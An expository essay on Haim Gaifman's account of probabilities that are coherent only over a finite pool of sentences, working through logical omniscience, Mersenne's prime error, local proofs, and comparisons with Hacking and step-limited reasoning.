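# Gaifman's account of probabilities that are coherent over a limited set of sentences

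## Why is uncertainty about arithmetic a problem for probability theory?

In 2004 the logician and philosopher Haim Gaifman published "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" in the journal *Synthese*. The paper concerns claims such as "this 400-bit number is prime". The rules of arithmetic fix whether such a claim is true, but a person who has had no chance to work it out may sensibly think it 70 per cent likely. The most basic rules of standard probability theory do not allow that 70 per cent.

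### Degrees of belief and their rules

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone about to throw a fair die has, ordinarily, a credence of 1/6 that it will land on three. Many philosophers hold that a reasonable person's credences obey the axioms of probability, which Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states as follows, with Pr(X) for the probability of X:

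- If X is a logical truth, Pr(X) = 1.
- If X is a logical falsehood, Pr(X) = 0.
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* applies the last rule to one throw of a die. The probability of "odd or less than 4" is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6, which is 4/6. Subtracting 2/6 avoids counting 1 and 3 twice, since each is odd and also less than 4.

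The best-known argument that people's beliefs should obey these rules is the Dutch book argument, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that a person with credence p in a claim should be willing to pay any amount under p dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true. Someone with credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that the same toss will land tails would then pay 59 cents for a ticket on each, spending $1.18 to get back exactly one dollar however the coin lands. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and a person's credences are coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against that person.

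Credences also change as people learn things. Under the usual rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E replaces Pr(X) with Pr(X given E), which is Pr(X and E) divided by Pr(E). Someone who learns that the die landed on an odd number should raise their credence in "three" from 1/6 to 1/3.

Modus ponens is the step from X and "if X then Y" to Y. For example, from "7 divides 91" and "if 7 divides 91, then 91 is not prime", we can conclude that 91 is not prime. A Boolean algebra is a collection of items with operations for "and", "or" and "not" that obey the usual laws of classical logic. The 64 possible sets of faces of a die form a Boolean algebra, where "and" gives the overlap of two sets, "or" gives their union and "not" gives the faces not in a set. Sentences form one too, provided that logically equivalent sentences, such as "A and B" and "B and A", count as a single item.

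### Why every primality claim gets 0 or 1

The probability axioms require logically equivalent sentences to have equal probability. Suppose X and Y are logically equivalent. Then "X or not-Y" is a logical truth and "X and not-Y" is a logical falsehood, so by the addition rule Pr(X) + Pr(not-Y) = 1. The same rule applied to Y and its negation gives Pr(Y) + Pr(not-Y) = 1. Hence Pr(X) = Pr(Y). In "Concerning Measures in First Order Calculi" (1964), Gaifman studied probabilities on the sentences of a formal language with "for all" and "there is", and there too equivalent sentences always have equal probability. Forty years later he wanted to relax this condition.

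The simplest way to find out whether a number n is prime is trial division, which means dividing n by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root. If n has any factors besides 1 and itself, one of them will turn up in that range. With 91, the search finds the factor 7. With 97, it is enough to try the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, which leave remainders of 1, 1, 2 and 6, so 97 is prime. Each step is elementary arithmetic that follows from a few axioms about addition, multiplication and order. Someone could therefore turn the whole calculation into a formal proof that n is prime, or a proof that it isn't.

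1. Let Ax be the conjunction of the axioms that the calculation uses, and let the person be certain of them, so that Pr(Ax) = 1.
2. Trial division ends after finitely many steps. So either "if Ax, then n is prime" or "if Ax, then n is not prime" is a logical truth.
3. Suppose it is "if Ax, then n is prime". Then Ax is logically equivalent to "Ax and n is prime", and since equivalent sentences have equal probability, Pr(Ax and n is prime) = 1.
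4. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. So Pr(n is prime) = 1.
5. If n is not prime, the same reasoning yields Pr(n is not prime) = 1, and so Pr(n is prime) = 0.

The argument requires only that a proof or refutation exists, not that anyone has done the divisions. For a 400-bit number there may be about 10^60 of them, far more than anyone could write down. The Dutch book argument leads to the same conclusion, because a person with credence 0.4 in a false primality claim would pay 39 cents for a ticket that cannot win.

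Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person is certain of every logical truth and is never less confident of a consequence than of what entails it. This was reasonable to require in the cases to which Bayesians first applied the theory. As Pettigrew points out, someone weighing two hypotheses about the bias of a coin can easily see how the hypotheses relate to the possible results of twenty tosses. His example of a case where it is not reasonable is a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's Law, the formula "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The formula is a logical truth, but few people can see this by looking. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure at first and to grow more confident as each of the four rows of the truth table comes out true.

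Some philosophers reply that logical omniscience is an ideal, and that the student is not to blame for falling short of it. They may be right, but the ideal is useless as advice about primality. It requires credence 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it is not, and the person does not know which.

### A remote digit of π

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012), first published in 1967, discusses an example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave that same year. Savage, whose work had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory's postulates imply that people should act on all the logical implications of what they know, so to comply fully, this person would have to compute the digit. That would be a waste if the prize is five dollars and the computation costs fifty. Most people would instead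 give each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10 and bet accordingly. But the axioms require one digit to have probability 1 and the other nine to have probability 0.

Someone betting on a die hidden under a cup lacks a fact that no amount of thinking will supply. Savage's bettor, who is betting on a digit of π, could work out the answer because the definition of π fixes every digit, but hasn't done the calculation.

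Conditionalization describes how someone learns the result of a die roll, but not how someone learns a digit of π by calculating it. Someone who lifts the cup and sees the die learns some E whose probability was below 1, and their other credences change in response. But if E is the result of a correct calculation, the axioms already gave it probability 1, so Pr(X given E) equals Pr(X) and no credence changes. The theory therefore implies that nobody ever learns anything by calculating, which is hard to believe, since people seem to learn the answer to a long division by working it out.

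### Mersenne's mistake

Gaifman gives a historical example of someone who was wrong about arithmetic without being foolish. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents n, up to 257, for which he took 2^n − 1 to be prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 31, 67, 127 and 257. He wrongly included 67 and 257, and left out 61, 89 and 107. The historian Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, thinks it obvious that Mersenne did not test all these numbers, and notes that he knew very well how hard it was to test numbers of 15 or 20 digits. Mersenne seems to have relied on a rule that Stillman Drake reconstructed from another of his texts: n should differ by 1 from a power of two, or by 3 from a power of four. Since 67 is 64 + 3, it fits the rule, so Mersenne had a reason to believe that 2^67 − 1 was prime, though nothing like a proof.

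Gaifman dates the refutation to 1903. In that year the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, which he printed in Cole (1903), *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Histories of number theory often date the refutation to 1876 and credit it to Édouard Lucas, who had devised tests that can show a number is not prime without finding a factor. The evidence for this earlier date is weaker than those histories suggest. Cole reports only that Lucas had announced that his calculations "indicate" that 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are not prime, and R. E. Powers found in 1911 that 2^89 − 1 is prime. Corry describes Lucas's remarks about 2^67 − 1 as unclear and even contradictory, and sees no way to decide whether he ever did the calculation correctly. Lehmer's *On Lucas's Test for the Primality of Mersenne's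 Numbers* says that Lucas stated and proved his tests confusedly, but had the facts he needed to prove that they work. Lucas may well have refuted the claim first, but Gaifman's date stands if a refutation has to be something that other people can check, as they can check Cole's with a single multiplication.

Cole's paper also records a mathematician's uncertainty about arithmetic before he resolved it. His method began with a table of "quadratic remainders", the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by the number under study. He wrote that if repeated attempts to isolate single primes in the table fail, there is "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number is composite. The attempts failed for 2^67 − 1. He then searched the first sixteen million numbers for a factor and found none, because the smaller factor is more than ten times that size. At that stage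 Cole had good reasons for a credence just short of 1 that the number was composite, although the probability axioms required exactly 1.

Mersenne's belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime contradicts ordinary arithmetic, which he also accepted. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so his beliefs strictly entailed that 6 is prime and that 2 + 2 = 5, though he believed neither. According to Gaifman, the error did not spread because few known deductions linked it to anything else Mersenne believed.

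Euclid had proved at least one such link: if 2^n − 1 is prime, then 2^(n−1) × (2^n − 1) is a perfect number, one that equals the sum of its proper factors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mersenne was interested in these primes because they yield perfect numbers, so his mistake about 2^67 − 1 led him to believe wrongly that 2^66 × (2^67 − 1) is perfect. The mistake affected this belief because he knew the deduction connecting the two, but it didn't affect his beliefs about basic multiplication. This seems to be how people reason, and it suggests that only the entailments within a person's reach ought to constrain that person's credences.

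### Why sentences have the probabilities

Another obstacle concerns what credences are about. On a common view, they are about propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds. The proposition that it rained in Paris yesterday, for example, is the set of all possible worlds in which it did. A person is unsure about a proposition when it is true in some of the worlds they haven't ruled out and false in others.

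Assigning credences to sets of possible worlds does not work for arithmetic. The product of Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 would be the same whatever the weather or the laws of physics, so there is no possible world in which 2^67 − 1 is prime. The set of worlds for that claim is therefore empty, as is the set for "2 = 3". If credences attach to sets of worlds, Mersenne could not have believed the first claim while rejecting the second.

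One could add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Pettigrew, following Hacking, does this by keeping a world on the list until the person has ruled it out, by reasoning or otherwise. Gaifman attaches probabilities to sentences instead. "2^67 − 1 is prime" and "2 = 3" are different sentences, and a person may have a short refutation of the second but not of the first. However, sentences are almost too easy to tell apart. "A and B" is a different sentence from "B and A", and nobody wants a theory that allows a reasonable person to think one likely and the other unlikely. Such a theory therefore has to specify which logical connections must constrain a person's probabilities.

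Gaifman proposes that a person's probabilities need to be coherent only over a finite set of sentences, called the pool, and only with respect to proofs whose lines are all in the pool. If no such proof establishes or refutes "n is prime", the sentence can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though arithmetic determines whether it is true.

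## What must an agent's probabilities satisfy within one finite set of sentences?

Gaifman's proposal of 2004 is easiest to follow next to the conditions in his paper of 1964. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, restate the older conditions. They describe an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and keeps revising it, and they use the conditions to show that its probabilities are coherent in the limit. In what follows, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and → "if ... then", and Greek letters stand for any sentences. Given a theory, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, the conditions of 1964 are:

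- If the theory proves α, then Pr(α) = 1.
- If the theory proves ¬α, then Pr(α) = 0.
- If the theory proves ¬(α ∧ β), then Pr(α ∨ β) = Pr(α) + Pr(β).

Here "proves" means only that a proof exists, so every primality claim gets probability 0 or 1. In 2004 Gaifman kept roughly these conditions but restricted which proofs count.

### Local proofs

S is the finite pool of sentences, and A is a set of accepted axioms, which the agent may use without proof. A contains logical axioms, axioms of the subject (for arithmetic, the basic facts about addition, multiplication and order) and theorems the agent already knows. A may be infinite, but only its members in S matter. Modus ponens can be the only rule of inference, because there are known axioms for "for all" and "there is" that make other rules unnecessary.

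A local proof of α is a finite list of sentences that ends with α. Every sentence in the list belongs to S and either is an accepted axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier sentences. A sentence is locally provable if it has a local proof.

Suppose that p, p → q and q → r are accepted axioms, and that the pool contains all three and also q and r. Then r has a five-line local proof: p, p → q, q, q → r, r. If q is removed from the pool, r no longer has a local proof, even though all three axioms remain, because the proof needs q as a line.

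That smaller pool contains q → r but not q. The account deliberately allows a pool to contain a sentence without containing its parts. Someone may remember Euclid's result in the form "if 2^127 − 1 is prime, then 2^126 × (2^127 − 1) is perfect" without ever having separately considered whether the second number is perfect. If a pool had to contain every part of its sentences, each remembered theorem would add sentences to the pool, and each addition could complete further proofs. The agent would then have to respect connections they had never had occasion to draw.

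Known theorems work in much the same way. A person who has read Cole's paper can accept his equation for the two factors of 2^67 − 1 as an axiom without repeating his search for them. They can also accept the conditional "if this equation holds, then 2^67 − 1 is not prime". If both are in the pool, and so is "2^67 − 1 is not prime", there is a local proof of three lines. The long multiplication that verifies the equation does not have to be in the pool. But a theorem in A that is outside S cannot be a line of any local proof, even if the agent would recognise it at once when reminded of it.

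### The four conditions

In section 2.1 of his paper Gaifman sketches four conditions on the agent's probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 as usual. Written with S for the pool and Pr for the probability function, they amount to the following:

- (I) If α is in both S and A, then Pr(α) = 1. The agent is certain of the accepted axioms in the pool.
- (II) If α is in S, then ¬α is in S, and Pr(¬α) = 1 − Pr(α). The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
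- (III) If α, β and α → β are in S, and Pr(α → β) = 1, then Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β). An agent who is certain that β holds if α does is at least as confident of β as of α.
- (IV) If α, β, α ∨ β and ¬(α ∧ β) are in S, and Pr(¬(α ∧ β)) = 1, then Pr(α ∨ β) = Pr(α) + Pr(β). For two sentences that the agent is certain are not both true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities.

Condition (I) is harmless only if A contains what the agent knows rather than everything arithmetic proves. If A contained every theorem of arithmetic, each true primality claim in the pool would immediately get probability 1, and the agent would again be logically omniscient about every sentence it had thought of.

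Conditions (III) and (IV) apply only when all the sentences they mention are in the pool. If α entails β by a long proof but α → β is not in the pool, condition (III) doesn't require β to be at least as probable as α. Even when α → β is in the pool, an agent who is 99 per cent sure of it may give α a higher probability than β.

No finite pool can satisfy condition (II) as literally stated, because if α is in the pool then so is ¬α, hence so is ¬¬α, and so on without end. The simplest repair is to count ¬¬α as the same sentence as α. This is consistent with the equation in (II), since applying it twice gives 1 − (1 − Pr(α)) = Pr(α). But it builds a small piece of logical knowledge into the framework, because the agent now automatically treats a double negation as the original sentence. To avoid that, one could instead drop the requirement that ¬α be in the pool and apply the equation only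 when both sentences are there.

### Why every locally provable sentence gets probability 1

Together, the conditions ensure that the agent is certain of every locally provable sentence, although none of them is stated in terms of proofs. The argument is by induction on the number of lines in the proof.

1. If the local proof of α has a single line, that line is α itself, and α must be an accepted axiom in the pool. By (I), Pr(α) = 1.
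2. Suppose the claim holds for all local proofs with fewer than n lines, and that α is the last line of one with n lines. If α is an accepted axiom, (I) applies again.
3. Otherwise α follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, β and β → α. Cutting the proof off after either of them leaves a shorter local proof of that line. So Pr(β) = 1 and Pr(β → α) = 1.
4. The sentences β, α and β → α are all lines of a local proof, so all three are in the pool. By (III), Pr(β) ≤ Pr(α). Since Pr(β) = 1 and no probability exceeds 1, Pr(α) = 1.

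By (II), the agent must also give probability 0 to any sentence whose negation is locally provable.

Step 4 depends on every line belonging to the pool. Suppose again that the pool contains p, p → q, q → r and r but not q, and that the agent is certain of p, p → q and q → r. Condition (III) cannot require the agent to be certain of q, because q has no probability, so it does not require certainty about r either. The agent may give r any probability.

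This looks absurd when the three sentences are short, because anyone who is certain of p and of p → q will think of q. But if q stands for thousands of lines of calculation that nobody has written down, it is less clear that the agent has overlooked anything they should have seen. The four conditions don't determine whether an agent's pool is reasonable.

If the accepted axioms are true, the conditions can always be satisfied by giving every true sentence in the pool probability 1 and every false one probability 0. A logically omniscient agent would have these probabilities, so the framework permits omniscience but doesn't require it. In the pool without q, another assignment of zeros and ones also satisfies the conditions. It agrees with the first on p, p → q and q → r, but gives r probability 0 and ¬r probability 1. This assignment is wrong about r, but an agent can't discover the error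 by reasoning only with sentences in the pool.

Averaging such assignments gives intermediate probabilities. If two probability functions satisfy the conditions, so does any weighted average of them with positive weights. The average clearly satisfies (I) and (II). For (III), suppose the average gives α → β probability 1. Then both functions must also give it probability 1, because neither can exceed 1 to make up for a shortfall in the other. By (III), each function gives β at least as much probability as α, so the average does too. The same reasoning works for (IV). Averaging the two assignments above with weights 0.2 and 0.8 therefore gives r a probability of 0.2 and keeps the three axioms at 1.

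An agent's probabilities can meet the conditions even if an accepted axiom is false. Mersenne took "2^67 − 1 is prime" as settled, so in this framework it could have been one of his accepted axioms. If the pool also contains a local proof that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, no probabilities can meet the conditions, because the claim and its negation would both need probability 1, which (II) forbids. Without such a proof, his mistake need not prevent his probabilities for the sentences in the pool from meeting the conditions.

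### Ordering the sentences of the pool

In ordinary logic, α is at least as strong as β when α → β is provable. In the local counterpart of this ordering, α stands below β, written α ≤ β, when a chain of locally provable conditionals α → γ₁, γ₁ → γ₂, ..., γₖ → β leads from α to β. The chain can be a single conditional α → β, and every sentence stands below itself.

Chains are necessary because a pool may lack the means to join two conditionals together. Suppose α → γ and γ → β are both locally provable. To derive α → β from them in a standard system, where modus ponens is the only rule, an agent needs these further lines:

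1. (γ → β) → (α → (γ → β)), a logical axiom
2. α → (γ → β), from line 1 and γ → β
3. (α → (γ → β)) → ((α → γ) → (α → β)), a logical axiom
4. (α → γ) → (α → β), from lines 2 and 3
5. α → β, from line 4 and α → γ

A pool may well contain the two conditionals but not all of these lines. The ordering is still transitive because it is defined by chains. If α ≤ β and β ≤ δ, joining the two chains end to end gives α ≤ δ.

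The relation α ≤ β does not always imply Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β). Each conditional in the chain is locally provable and so has probability 1, but condition (III) prevents the probability from falling across a link only if both of the sentences the link connects are in the pool. A pool may contain a conditional without its parts. Suppose α → γ and γ → β are accepted axioms in the pool and γ is not in it. Then α ≤ β by the definition, but the conditions allow Pr(α) = 0.7 and Pr(β) = 0.4.

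The natural remedy is to require the pool to include the intermediate sentences γ₁, ..., γₖ, so that Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β) follows from (III). Adding this inequality as a separate condition whenever any chain exists would let sentences outside the pool influence the agent's probabilities, which the definition of local proof is meant to prevent.

Two sentences α and β are locally equivalent if α ≤ β and β ≤ α. With the remedy in place, locally equivalent sentences have equal probability. This is a much weaker demand than the old one, that all logically equivalent sentences have equal probability, because it applies only when the agent can get from each sentence to the other within the pool.

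### When the ordering gives a Boolean algebra

The Boolean algebra for ordinary arithmetic treats provably equivalent sentences as one item. All theorems are therefore at the top, and all refutable sentences, including "2^67 − 1 is prime" and "2 = 3", are at the bottom. The local algebra is the Boolean algebra that instead treats locally equivalent sentences as one item, and in it a primality claim can lie between the top and the bottom.

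For example, let t be "1 = 1" and let a be "n is prime", for some large n that the agent hasn't tested. Suppose the pool contains t, a, their negations, and the conditionals a → t, ¬a → t, ¬t → a and ¬t → ¬a. The agent accepts all four conditionals, which they can do without knowing anything about n, since t is an axiom. Then ¬t is below both a and ¬a, which are both below t. These four sentences form a Boolean algebra of the same shape as the one for a single coin toss, where heads and tails lie between the impossible outcome and the certain one. But under the full rules of ordinary arithmetic, a would be equivalent to either t or ¬t.

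Not every pool yields an algebra. If a pool contains only a, b and their negations, with no conditionals, then no sentence is below any other, and the pool has no top or bottom. In general, the sentences need a top and a bottom. Any two need a greatest sentence below both, to serve as their "and", and a least sentence above both, to serve as their "or". Each sentence needs a complement to serve as its "not", and "and" must distribute over "or".

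If the definition of the ordering is taken literally, no interesting finite pool meets these requirements for all of its members. A longest sentence in the pool can stand below the top only if the pool also contains a conditional with that sentence as its "if" part, and this conditional would be longer. So the algebra has to leave some sentences out. In the example, t, a and their negations belong to the algebra, while the four conditionals are used only in proofs. This works, but it is slightly awkward because someone has to choose which sentences to include.

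### Extending the probabilities to Boolean combinations

In a second version of Gaifman's framework, the agent's probabilities cover the pool's Boolean closure, S+, which contains every sentence that can be built from members of the pool with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Every sentence in S+ therefore has a probability, but local proofs can still use only sentences in S.

The four conditions alone allow some probabilities that look unreasonable. Let n be a very large number, let a be "n is a multiple of 1001", and let c be "n is a multiple of 13". Suppose the pool contains a, c, a → c and their negations, and the agent accepts none of them as axioms. Conditions (I) to (IV) then permit Pr(a) = 0.7, Pr(c) = 0.4 and Pr(a → c) = 0.1. In classical logic, a → c is false only when a is true and c is false, so it is true whenever c is. An agent with these probabilities would pay 39 cents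 for a one-dollar ticket on c and 89 cents for one on ¬(a → c). At most one ticket can win, so the agent would lose at least 28 cents. Anyone who understands how "if ... then" works can see this without knowing anything about multiples.

The version over S+ rules such cases out. A truth table can describe this version. The table's units are the members of the pool that one cannot build from other members with the connectives. In the pool just described, the units are a and c, since a → c and the negations are built from them. A pool with k units has a table of 2^k rows, one for each way of making the units true or false.

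1. Strike out every row in which an accepted axiom in the pool is false.
2. Give each remaining row a weight of at least 0, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Let Pr(X), for any X in S+, be the total weight of the rows in which X is true.

These probabilities satisfy all four earlier conditions. Condition (III) holds because if Pr(α → β) = 1, the rows that make α true and β false have no weight, so β gets at least as much weight as α.

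Local proofs don't need a separate check. In every row where β and β → α are true, α is true too, so modus ponens preserves truth in each row. If the accepted axioms are true in all the remaining rows, every locally provable sentence is therefore true in them as well.

The paper's fifth note is about extending local equivalence to S+. In terms of the table, two sentences of S+ are equivalent if they have the same truth value in every remaining row. This keeps the equivalences that come from chains inside the pool and adds those that depend only on the meanings of the connectives, such as the equivalence of "a and c" with "c and a". Replacing part of a sentence with something equivalent also always gives a sentence equivalent to the original.

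The resulting algebra exists as long as at least one row remains, so the problem with longest sentences disappears. Each item in the algebra corresponds to a set of rows, just as each item in the algebra for a die corresponds to a set of faces. S+ contains infinitely many sentences, but if four rows remain, there are only 16 sets of rows and therefore 16 items. If no row remains, truth tables alone show that the accepted axioms in the pool contradict one another, and no probabilities over S+ can meet the requirements.

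The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* defends a similar demand. It argues that a Bayesian agent must be certain of the tautological combinations of the atomic sentences in its language, but need not be certain of every mathematical theorem. For example, it could give Fermat's last theorem a probability below 1. In the version over S+, the agent must be certain of such tautologies and also of the accepted axioms in the pool. Without the requirement about axioms, an agent could know that 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and still let this have no effect on its other probabilities.

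### What the extension demands of the agent

Peirce's Law shows how much stricter the second version is. Suppose p, q and the whole formula are in the pool, and the agent hasn't accepted the formula as an axiom. The formula is true in all four rows of the truth table, so its probability over S+ must be 1 from the start. The original conditions, (I) to (IV), permit a probability of 0.5 if the pool contains no local proof of the formula. Pettigrew's student, who is unsure of the formula until the table is complete, could satisfy the original conditions but not the extended ones.

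The remaining rows of the table partly resemble the worlds that a person has not yet ruled out in Pettigrew's account. Pettigrew requires each sentence to be true or false at each such world, but he lets a world break the rules of truth tables until the person has done the reasoning that excludes it. Every row of the table obeys those rules from the start.

The extension can also require certainty in a sentence that has no local proof. Suppose the agent accepts b ∨ d and ¬b, and the pool contains these two sentences, b, d and the required negations. The pool has no conditional, so modus ponens cannot be applied and d has no local proof. The four conditions therefore allow Pr(d) = 0.5. But over S+, d must have probability 1, because every row that makes b ∨ d true and b false makes d true.

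The choice of basic units affects which probabilities an agent may have. The earlier pool contains p, p → q, q → r and r but not q. Because q is missing, the truth table treats p → q and q → r as single units, and r can still have any probability. If the table split these conditionals into their parts and gave q its own column, r would have to have probability 1, as if q had been in the pool. Treating such sentences as units therefore seems better, since leaving q out was supposed to make a difference. But the table can then ignore logical relations between a unit and other sentences. For instance, the agent may give p → q a lower probability than ¬p, although ¬p entails p → q.

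### An entailment that places no constraint on the probabilities

We can now treat the probabilities of a and c properly over S+. Since 1001 = 11 × 91 and 91 = 7 × 13, n is a multiple of 91 if it is a multiple of 1001, and a multiple of 13 if it is a multiple of 91. Let m be "n is a multiple of 91". The agent knows both connections, so a → m and m → c are accepted axioms, but neither they nor m are in the pool, which still contains only a, c, a → c and their negations. Perhaps a friend who is often right has told the agent that n is a multiple of 1001, and the agent has not thought of 91.

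In ordinary logic the two axioms together entail a → c. Locally there is no proof of it, since the pool contains no accepted axioms at all, and no row of the table has to go. The agent may weight the rows like this:

| Row | Weight |
|---|---|
| a true, c true | 0.3 |
| a true, c false | 0.4 |
| a false, c true | 0.1 |
| a false, c false | 0.2 |

Adding up the rows gives Pr(a) = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and Pr(c) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The conditional a → c is true in every row except the second, so Pr(a → c) = 0.6. With the same Pr(a) and Pr(c), the agent could have divided probability among the rows differently and given a → c any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, but not 0.1, which the four conditions alone would permit.

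A logically omniscient agent who accepted the same axioms would have to give the second row a weight of 0, since every multiple of 1001 is a multiple of 13. Here the second row has the largest weight of the four, and the agent thinks a is more likely than c although a entails c. The framework allows this because the row is impossible only because of a → m and m → c, and the agent would have to add m and both of these conditionals to the pool before the row was excluded from the table.

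## Why limit the sentences and not the number of proof steps?

Gaifman considered limiting the number of proof steps but rejected this in favour of limiting the pool of sentences. A step limit looks like a natural way to model a reasoner with limited resources, since someone may manage three or four steps of deduction in their head but not three thousand. Gaifman also disagreed with Hacking's 1967 theory, which limits neither steps nor sentences but ties probabilities to what a person knows.

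### Hacking's theory

Hacking assigns a person's probabilities to the sentences of that person's "personal language". He calls a sentence personally possible for someone if they do not know it to be false. For Savage's bettor, all ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" are personally possible, although the definition of π makes nine of them false.

Hacking weakens the standard axioms about logical truths and about "or", so that each applies only to what the person knows:

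- If the person knows p, then Pr(p) = 1.
- If the person knows that p and q are not both true, then Pr(p or q) = Pr(p) + Pr(q).

How much these axioms demand depends on what counts as knowing. If everyone who knew p and "if p then q" also knew q, they would know every consequence of what they know, and logical omniscience would return. Hacking avoids this by treating knowledge as an "examiner" would, giving people credit for what they can produce and not for everything that follows from it. On this view, someone may know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. For example, someone may know that 7 divides 91, and that if 7 divides 91 then 91 is not prime, and still think 91 is prime when asked.

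This kind of failure is common. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who needs someone to explain a position to him, though he already knew that his opponent's bishop could make the relevant move. The explanation gives him no new information about the board.

### Why a limit on steps is not transitive

Let a step be one use of modus ponens, and suppose an agent can take at most three. Let x be some particular number, and consider these five equations:

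1. 4x + 6 = 22 (call this α)
2. 4x = 16
3. x = 4 (call this β)
4. 3x = 12
5. 3x + 5 = 17 (call this γ)

The agent accepts conditionals in both directions between each equation and the next, but none that skip an equation. With a limit of three steps, they can get from α to β and from β to γ, which take two steps each, but not from α to γ, which takes four. The same is true in the other direction. So α and β are equivalent within three steps, and so are β and γ, but α and γ are not.

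"Equivalent within three steps" can describe the effort a proof takes, but it can't define a Boolean algebra, which has to treat equivalent sentences as a single item. If α and β are equivalent within three steps, and so are β and γ, but α and γ are not, then α and β would be the same item, β and γ would be the same item, and α and γ would be different items, which is impossible. Because the relation isn't transitive, it isn't an equivalence relation and doesn't yield an algebra.

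The limit on proof steps would have no effect even if we gave up on the algebra and required only that sentences equivalent within three steps have equal probability. If Pr(α) = 0.7, the rule requires Pr(β) = 0.7, and since β is within three steps of γ, Pr(γ) = 0.7 as well. The agent must therefore give α and γ the same probability, even though the connection between them is too long for the agent to work out. With longer chains, the same requirement applies to sentences any number of steps apart.

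Certainty spreads in the same way. Many people think a rational person must at least accept whatever follows by one simple step, such as modus ponens, from what they already know. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that this demand already amounts to logical omniscience. Some systems of simple steps are complete for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is", so every consequence can be reached by a sequence of such steps. A person who always accepted the result of the next step would therefore accept every first-order consequence of what they know.

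The obvious way to restore transitivity is to take the transitive closure of the original relation, which counts two sentences as equivalent whenever a chain of links of at most three steps each connects them. This removes the limit, because we can cut a derivation of 3,000 steps into 1,000 links of three steps each. If later steps use several earlier results, each link can carry those results forward as one long conjunction.

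Gaifman's local ordering also uses chains, but they don't remove his limit, because every conditional in them must belong to the finite pool. The pool indirectly limits the length of proofs too. A proof never needs to repeat a line, so if the pool has 500 sentences, any sentence with a local proof has one of at most 500 lines.

Someone who prefers a limit on steps can reply that we should count only from the accepted axioms. The agent would then have to be certain of everything provable from them in at most three steps, but could not restart the count from a result already proved. This avoids the spread of certainty. But suppose that β takes exactly three steps to prove and that β → γ is an axiom. The agent must be certain of both, but need not be certain of γ, which takes a fourth step. This conflicts with Gaifman's condition (III), which would require certainty about γ too if all three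 sentences were in the pool.

### Proving every theorem in one step

In the sixth note of his paper, Gaifman argues that a limit on steps may restrict nothing even when we count from the axioms. He relies on a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953. Craig showed that if a machine can list the theorems of a theory, then the theory has a set of axioms that a machine can recognise. His method also lets us choose the axioms so that every theorem follows from them by a single use of modus ponens. For arithmetic, it can work like this:

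1. List all finite strings of symbols, with shorter strings before longer ones and strings of the same length in alphabetical order. Every proof in arithmetic is somewhere on this list.
2. Whenever string number N is a proof of a sentence θ, adopt as a new axiom the conjunction θ ∧ (θ ∧ (θ ∧ ...)), with N copies of θ.
3. To check whether a sentence is one of these axioms, a machine counts the copies of θ, finds the string with that number, and checks whether it is a proof of θ.
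4. The conditional from this long conjunction to θ is an instance of an ordinary logical axiom, X ∧ Y → X. With the conjunction and the conditional, one use of modus ponens gives θ.

The new axioms prove the same theorems as the old ones, because each new axiom repeats something the old axioms already prove. But now every theorem has a three-line proof, including "2^67 − 1 is not prime" and every true claim that a particular number is prime. An agent with these axioms and a limit of one proof step would have to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic.

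Counting steps ignores both the difficulty of recognising an axiom and the size of the sentences. Checking that the conjunction is an axiom still means reading the original proof of θ, which the number of copies encodes. The conjunctions are also enormous. If the alphabet has 50 symbols, the axiom for a proof of only 100 symbols contains more than 10^168 copies of θ. Nobody could use a sentence that long in a proof, so it would not be in anyone's pool.

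Nobody reasons with axioms like these, and a limit of three steps from the usual axioms of arithmetic would restrict an agent a great deal. So Craig's theorem shows only that a limit on steps is not enough without some restriction on the axioms, and Gaifman's own framework also depends on a sensible choice of accepted axioms. However, a finite pool contains only finitely many sentences for the agent to be certain of, no matter how many axioms they accept. The argument about transitivity seems stronger to me, since it also applies to ordinary axioms.

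Pettigrew avoids both kinds of limit by asking whether further reasoning would be worth the effort. His account doesn't have to specify exactly how long a deduction people can manage, or define an "impoverished language" that contains all their reasoning at a given time.

### Certain of the premises but not of the conclusion

Hacking and Gaifman disagree most clearly about an agent for whom Pr(α) = Pr(α → β) = 1. Let α be "7 divides 91" and β be "91 is not prime". Hacking allows the agent to give β a probability of 0.3, but Gaifman does not. If β is in the pool along with the other two sentences, condition (III) requires Pr(β) = 1, and if β is not in the pool or its Boolean closure, Pr(β) is undefined.

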